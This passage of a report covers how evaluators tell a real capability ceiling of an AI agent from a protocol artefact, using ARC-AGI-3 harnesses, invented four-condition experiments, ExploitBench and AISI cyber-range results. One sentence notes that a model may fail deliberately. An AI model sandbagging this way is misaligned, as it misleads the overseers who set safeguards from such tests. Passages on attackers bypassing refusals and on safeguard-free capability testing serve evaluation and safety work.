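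*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that did something similar with files. Built for the ARC Prize competition, it used a compressed open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its ideas with short series of actions and recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remained when its context window filled up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the files. The score also can't be compared directly with those above because the competition's games and conditions were different.

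Even under the Standard harness, good notes can help a model a great deal. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes. One note combined a turn counter with the player's position, the direction it faced and what it was carrying. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser in information than those of other models. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model decides what it will need later and writes it down.

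In the experiments by Froger and colleagues, carrying memory forward gave no clear benefit on average and sometimes did harm. Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast with these results. Their programming problems could be solved without experience of the earlier ones, so old material could easily be a distraction. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who has forgotten the first four levels lacks most of the information needed for the fifth. The difference between the two harnesses is also not a sequential gap, because neither harness runs the levels in fresh sessions.

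### Failures that memory does not explain

Some early failures came from wrong ideas that a better memory would have preserved. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. It used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for its plan to work anyway. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Because of its mistaken theory, the model settled on a plan to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Passing level 1 hurt the model on level 2 in one respect, because it had made the model confident in a false rule.

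In another game, ar25, Opus 4.7 correctly saw that movements were mirrored and cleared the first level. On the second, it discovered the new rule, that the mirror line could move, but then inferred other rules that did not exist. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirroring, but it kept comparing the game to others, such as Tetris and Pong, and never settled on a plan. GPT-5.5 may have lost track of its own conclusions, but the recordings are weak evidence about the effect of the normal harness because ARC Prize used a different test mode to make the model describe its thinking.

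The test software kept the models of early 2026 from showing all they could do, but those models also had real difficulty with the games. Even when Sol retained its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the public games, and scores under the Standard harness rose greatly from one model to the next.

It is unclear how general the later gains are. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from this kind of game, though Witness cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president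 of ARC Prize, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning. If Ning is right, training on similar puzzles can raise a model's ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 more than its ceiling on other tests.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize argues for a plain common harness because it wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. A harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human solutions. This is clearly not evidence of reasoning, but there are many intermediate cases, in which a developer who has seen some of the games picks tools and strategies that suit them.

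Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games that let the model search its own history of moves with code. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the harness on the rest of the public games with Opus 4.6. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the score was 0% with and without it.

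*ARC-AGI-3* overstates how clearly this shows that performance with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness appears to have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. The results do support another of ARC Prize's conclusions, that the grid format was not what held models back.

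The second argument for a common harness is fairness. If each developer supplies its own harness, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better memory management. ARC Prize also tries to give people and AI systems the same conditions, and its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

The argument from human testing conditions can support either side. The testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every action puts the model in a position no tester was in. ARC Prize answers that the model can write notes, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with those alone. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but it is less suited to finding the hardest game a present model can solve.

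OpenAI argues that tests should run models with the settings people use in practice. Its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex retain that reasoning. A harness that removes it tests the model in a state that few customers will encounter. OpenAI also notes that it had traced at least one earlier surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

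On this view, giving every model the same interface doesn't necessarily treat them equally, because the interface may suit some models' training better than others'. The December results fit this, since changing the harness raised one model's score by 16.5 points and another's by 47.7. The interfaces also may not have been equal to begin with. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection, without features that Anthropic's connection already offered.

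François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

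Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test. A harness like the one from Duke is harder to classify, because searching a record with code is a general technique even if its developers tuned it on these games. The boundary may also move. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will be built into model developers' products, just as step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and became a feature of OpenAI's o1.

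ARC Prize's policy is now to report both conditions separately and label each result, but its *Results* page does not yet do so. One column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without labeling the first as a Standard harness score and the second as a Provider Adapter score.

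## Telling a real ceiling from an artefact of the protocol

An agent that keeps failing one level may lack the ability the level requires. It may also be missing something it would have learned on earlier levels, relying on an incorrect note it wrote, or running out of budget. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that kept more of one model's memory raised that model's best score by 37 points, so an evaluator cannot identify the cause of failure from a low score alone. Running the same level under four conditions can separate several of these explanations.

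### Four ways to run level 4

An agent other than the one in the running example might usually pass levels 1 to 3 but seem stuck at level 4. The evaluator would then run level 4 thirty times in each condition, with the same model, harness and budget for that level.

In the first condition, the agent attempts level 4 alone in a fresh session. In the second, it works through levels 1 to 3 first and keeps its conversation, notes and files, and a failure does not end the run. In the third, it also works through levels 1 to 3, but the evaluator then deletes everything the agent wrote or remembers and leaves the rest of the environment as it is. In the fourth, the agent starts in a fresh session with correct notes on what levels 1 to 3 teach. These notes must not contain the solution to level 4, or the condition would only test whether the agent can follow instructions.

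Here are some invented results:

| Condition | Passes in 30 runs | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 alone | 3 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| After levels 1 to 3, memory kept | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| After levels 1 to 3, memory wiped | 4 | 13% | 5% to 30% |
| Level 4 alone, with correct notes | 20 | 67% | 49% to 81% |

These are Wilson intervals, which for a pass rate *p* in *n* runs are

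(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. The simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly with few runs and extreme rates. For 3 passes in 30, it gives an interval that starts below zero.

When the agent keeps its memory from levels 1 to 3, its pass rate on level 4 is 50 points higher than when it attempts that level alone (95% interval 26 to 67). Wiping the memory removes nearly all of this gain, so the gain does not come from anything else that changed during the earlier levels, such as the state of the environment. Giving the agent correct notes without any practice raises the rate by 57 points (33 to 72). The agent therefore failed level 4 mainly because it lacked information from the earlier levels, which it can use when it has it.

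The success rate is 7 points higher with correct notes than with the agent's own memory, but the interval for this difference runs from −17 to 29 points, so the agent's own notes may be as good as the evaluator's or much worse. It is also uncertain whether level 4 is within the agent's ceiling at 50% success, because the intervals for the two higher rates both include 50%. If the true rate is about 60%, it would take roughly 100 runs to rule out 50%.

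### Other patterns and what they suggest

The same four conditions can produce very different results. The table shows invented numbers of passes in 30 runs.

| Alone | Memory kept | Memory wiped | Correct notes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 20 | The agent needs information from earlier levels |
| 18 | 5 | 17 | 19 | Its own memory interferes |
| 18 | 5 | 4 | 19 | Earlier levels damaged the environment |
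| 3 | 4 | 3 | 20 | It does not learn or keep the lessons |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 5 | The notes leave out something useful, such as a script |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | It may lack the ability, or something else may be blocking it |

When memory interferes, the agent can do level 4, and a user can restore its performance by clearing the session. Thirty runs are enough to detect interference as large as that in the table, but not the losses of about six points that Froger and colleagues measured for DeepSeek v4 Pro. With a pass rate near 50%, an evaluator would need about 1,100 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

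When an agent fails to learn, working through the earlier levels does not help it, though correct notes would. The evaluator can look for the cause in the notes the agent wrote. If the right lessons are missing, the agent either did not work them out or did not record them. If they are there, the agent may have trouble finding or applying them among everything else in its memory, which the evaluator can test by starting a fresh session with only those notes.

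The last row looks most like a real ceiling. The agent passed only 3 of 30 runs even with correct notes, so its true pass rate is probably below 26%. But a broken task, a missing tool or too small a budget would produce the same four numbers, and the checks later in this section are mainly for this case.

### Why the second condition has no gate

Suppose the agent passes all of the first three levels in 20 of the 30 runs with memory. It then has good notes, and it passes level 4 in 17 of those 20 runs. In the other ten runs, it fails at least one earlier level, carries poor notes forward and passes level 4 only once, which brings the total to the 18 passes in the table.

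With a gate, the ten weaker runs would never reach level 4. The evaluator would record 17 passes in 20 attempts, or 85%, which describes the agent's performance only when its earlier work has gone well. Counting the ten missing runs as failures would give 57%, which is close to the true 60% here but treats a failure on level 2 as a failure on level 4. If the evaluator pooled many ladders, those still represented at level 4 would also be mostly the easy ones, as in the earlier example of survivor selection.

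A gate can completely hide interference between levels. An agent that writes down a mistaken version of a rule on level 2 will often fail that level, so the gate removes the runs in which the false note would have most hurt performance on level 4.

Without a gate, an agent can reach level 4 without a file it needed to produce on level 3. The evaluator then has to supply a correct copy, and should do so in the other conditions too.

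### Supplying the building blocks

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, November 2026) makes a comparison similar to the one between level 4 alone and level 4 with correct notes. Its benchmark tests whether a system can work out rules by watching. A learner sees pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a hidden program has changed the objects in them, for instance by moving a shape up and then rotating it. Nobody tells the learner which operations exist or which ones the program used.

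The benchmark has eight levels, with longer programs at higher levels. On each level, the learner trains on 250,000 pairs and then has to predict the final grid exactly in at least 80% of 10,000 test tasks. If it falls short, the run ends. A learner that reaches 80% before training on a level can skip the training and move on.

All seven methods that Baek and colleagues tested stalled within the first two levels. They then built a diagnostic learner that received the true list of operations and software to carry them out. It still had to find the combination that explained each change. The results depended heavily on the benchmark's mode, which sets the number of objects and operations:

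| Mode | Objects | Options per step | Highest level passed by the seven methods | Highest level passed with true operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Single-B | 1 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi-A | 2 | 22 | None | 3 |
| Multi-B | 3 | 216 | None | None |

In the simplest mode, the diagnostic learner, which was given the true operations, cleared every level, so the higher levels were possible. Having to discover the operations was probably a large part of what held the other methods back. This comparison is less clean than the four conditions above because the diagnostic learner was a different kind of system, rather than one of the seven given extra information. Its search procedure scored about 85% on level 1 of both single-object modes before any training. The researchers also chose some of its settings using the public test tasks.

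Its failure in Multi-B does not establish a ceiling either, because a wider search might have got further. At each step, the search kept at most 16 ways to continue each partial program. That covers all eight options in the simplest mode but less than a tenth of the 216 in Multi-B, so the search could easily discard the correct step.

The benchmark also shows how much ability a strict gate can leave unmeasured. Baek and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 tasks from each level, without training it on the pairs. Each task came with two to five worked examples of the same hidden program. The model scored between 51% and 64% on level 1, depending on the mode, so a gated run would have ended there with no levels passed. But because they tested each level separately, they found that the model could still solve 30% to 40% of the tasks on level 8.

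In Single-A, the model scored 55% on level 4 and 47% on level 5, so its ceiling is level 4 if the required success rate is 50%. Most of the difference between "no levels" and "level 4" comes from the required success rate, since the model did not reach 80% on any level. But with a gate, the evaluator would not have seen how slowly the model's success rate fell as the programs got longer.

### How many observations a session provides

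The intervals for the four conditions assume that every run is a separate observation. This is true only if the agent works through levels 1 to 3 again before each attempt at level 4.

An evaluator might save money by having the agent play levels 1 to 3 only five times and starting six attempts at level 4 from a saved copy of each session. This also gives 30 attempts, but the six from one session all begin with the same notes, so a mistake in those notes may make all six fail. Suppose the five sessions lead to 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0 passes. The total is again 18 of 30, but the results mostly show that three sessions produced good notes and two produced bad ones.

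Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number from each session, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two results from the same session are than two from different sessions. It is 0 if the session makes no difference and 1 if every attempt from a session has the same result. For these five sessions, the standard estimate of ρ is about 0.77, so

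30 / (1 + 5 × 0.77) ≈ 6

The 30 attempts provide about as much information as six independent ones.

The evaluator can also get an interval without estimating ρ, by using a bootstrap that treats each session as a single unit:

1. Draw five sessions at random from the five, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the pass rate across all the attempts in the sessions drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

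For these data, the interval runs from 23% to 97%, compared with 42% to 75% when the evaluator treats all 30 attempts as independent. The wider interval now overlaps the one for level 4 alone, so the case that memory helps is much weaker. Even 23% to 97% may be too narrow, because a bootstrap over only five sessions tends to underestimate the uncertainty. Reducing that uncertainty would take more sessions, since more attempts from the same five would hardly help.

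The same problem arises when an evaluator scores every task in a long session. The programming tests by Froger and colleagues contain 420 tasks but only 11 sequences of about 38 tasks each. With a hypothetical ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 89, and with a ρ of 0.3 it would be about 35.

Comparing the same sequences in both conditions recovers some of the lost precision. On these tasks, the margin of error for Opus 4.6's success rate is about 3.5 points in fresh sessions and 3.4 in continuous ones, but only 0.9 for the gap between them. Each score is uncertain because some codebases are harder than others, but this variation largely cancels out of the gap when the researchers resample matched sequences.

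### Further checks on a suspected ceiling

If an agent still fails with correct notes, the evaluator can change other things one at a time.

| Check | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent succeeds occasionally, but the evaluator happened to see only failures |
| More time, turns or text | The budget ran out before the agent could finish |
| A better harness | The software withheld memory or tools, or rejected the format of correct answers |
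| Fine-tuning on similar tasks | The model has most of the ability but does not use it when prompted |
| A success by a person or another model | The task is impossible or its grader is broken |

**Attempts.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At a 30% pass rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail about 17% of the time. When a larger number of runs, *n*, all fail, the upper bound on the pass rate is roughly 3/*n*, as described earlier.

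AISI also plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had processed, up to 100 million. If such a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator hasn't yet found the limit of the agent's ability. For several models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five that went on to 100 million, so a change in the slope at 10 million could arise because the average includes different runs after that point.

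Testing the harness fully means rerunning the agent with different software, as in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison. Sometimes existing results can rule out one fault as the cause of a failure. On level 1 of their benchmark, Baek and colleagues found that 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 175 wrong answers were not valid grids. Even if all 21 had been correct, the model would have scored at most 69% in any mode, below the 80% needed to pass.

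Briefly fine-tuning a model on similar tasks can show whether it was close to succeeding, but the result depends on whether the training matches the test. In the training experiment by Froger and colleagues, the model's average reward rose by 91% when it practised tasks after a long saved history, but by only 3% when it practised the same tasks singly in fresh sessions. Someone who saw only the 3% gain might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so success after extensive training does not show that the original model had the ability.

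An agent may fail a task because the task is broken. One valid success shows that a task is possible, but only under the conditions of that success. If a person solves it in a browser with a mouse, it may still be impossible for an agent that works from screenshots and has a limit of 50 turns. If nobody has passed the task, the evaluator should at least run a known solution through the grader.

A model may also fail deliberately, which repeated failures cannot rule out, so evaluators need other evidence that it is trying to succeed.

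### One model passes where eight stall

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) includes several of these checks. It tested nine models on 41 known software flaws and recorded how far each got through five stages of an attack. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and the paper counted a stage as reached if the model got there in any of the three.

Each rate in the table is the number of flaws on which a model reached that stage, divided by the number on which it reached the stage before. The rates are approximate because the calculation assumes that a model reaching one stage had also reached the previous one.

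| Model | Stage 1 to 2 | Stage 2 to 3 | Stage 3 to 4 | Stage 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 35 of 37 | 21 of 35 | 18 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 of 41 | 13 of 27 | 2 of 13 | 1 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 40 | 16 of 23 | 0 of 16 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 of 41 | 12 of 24 | 0 of 12 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 of 41 | 0 of 16 | – | – |

A single pass-or-fail score for the whole attack would have made most of these models look the same. The stages show that Kimi K2.6 stalled after stage 2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 stalled after stage 3. GPT-5.5 reached stage 5 once but did not complete it. The eight models other than Mythos Preview moved from stage 3 to stage 4 in only 2 of 54 cases (4%), compared with 60% for Mythos Preview.

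Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's rate for that step at nearly 100%, but they calculated it only on the 21 flaws where the model had reached stage 4 or beyond. This is another case of survivor selection, and it guarantees a high rate. A better estimate is 21 of 35. The difference from the other models is still very large.

Mythos Preview completed the attack on 18 flaws, so those 18 tasks were possible with the same environment, harness and number of turns. The researchers conclude that neither an impossible benchmark nor too few turns explains why the other models stalled. Mythos Preview's success supports this conclusion well for the 18 tasks, but not for the other 23. A turn limit that is high enough for one model may also be too low for a slower one. The researchers respond that the failed runs had widely varying numbers of turns left and did not cluster at the limit.

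Some models may have left turns unused because they gave up early. In a second set of runs, the harness prompted them to keep going and to submit what they had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached stage 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16. OpenAI's own coding harness helped GPT-5.5 complete the attack on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run. These changes affected how far individual models got, but none came close to explaining the gap of 18 completed attacks between Mythos Preview and the rest.

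The stall was thus probably a real limit of those eight models in May 2026, at least with these harnesses and without further training. But in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark.

### Ceilings in safety decisions

When a developer concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous, it may decide that the model needs fewer safeguards. A false ceiling can therefore lead it to release a dangerous model without enough protection. Overestimating the model's ability can cause delays and refusals of harmless requests, but these are usually easier to reverse.

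Suppose level 4 in the four-condition example were a dangerous task. A developer who tested it only in fresh sessions would report a pass rate of 10%. A malicious user who first took the agent through the easier levels, or who already had the right notes, could succeed 60% to 67% of the time. Even at a 10% pass rate, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For a task like this, the relevant ceiling is the highest pass rate that a realistic attacker could reach. It may be lower than the rate with correct notes if attackers could not get the information in them.

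Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, therefore call for strong elicitation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Otherwise, a refusal would look like inability, although an attacker might find a way around it.

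OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it strengthened its safeguards for the model. A false ceiling in testing could have led OpenAI to leave these safeguards out. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to bypass its restrictions. In tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and expanded its monitoring of them.

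#### How quickly a limit can fall

AISI's results in 2026 show that even a correct ceiling can soon be out of date. The network that Mythos Preview completed in April was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

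Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even 78% would be a large improvement on a model that never succeeded.

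AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which is appropriate for measuring ability, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could achieve. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These conditions make it uncertain how the models would do against a defended company, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed even with them.

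GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not show how close it was to succeeding, and AISI now needs a harder network to find the newer models' limit.

Results at several levels of difficulty can give more warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
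| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who looked only at the elite tasks, the hardest category, would see no progress between the two models, despite large gains in the other three categories. The order of the categories is also questionable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The two models' zero scores on the elite tasks are therefore a weak basis for predicting how long models will keep failing them.

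### What to report with a ceiling

Anyone who publishes a ceiling should state:

- the success rate that defines it, and the pass rate at each level with an interval, as in the ExploitBench results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026);
- the number of attempts at each level and the number of separate sessions they came from;
- which levels the agent failed and which it never attempted;
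- what the agent could carry from one level to the next, and which harness and model version it used;
- the budget, and whether results were still improving when it ran out;
- whether a person or another model has passed the level under comparable conditions;
- what else the evaluator tried in order to raise the score, and when the tests took place.
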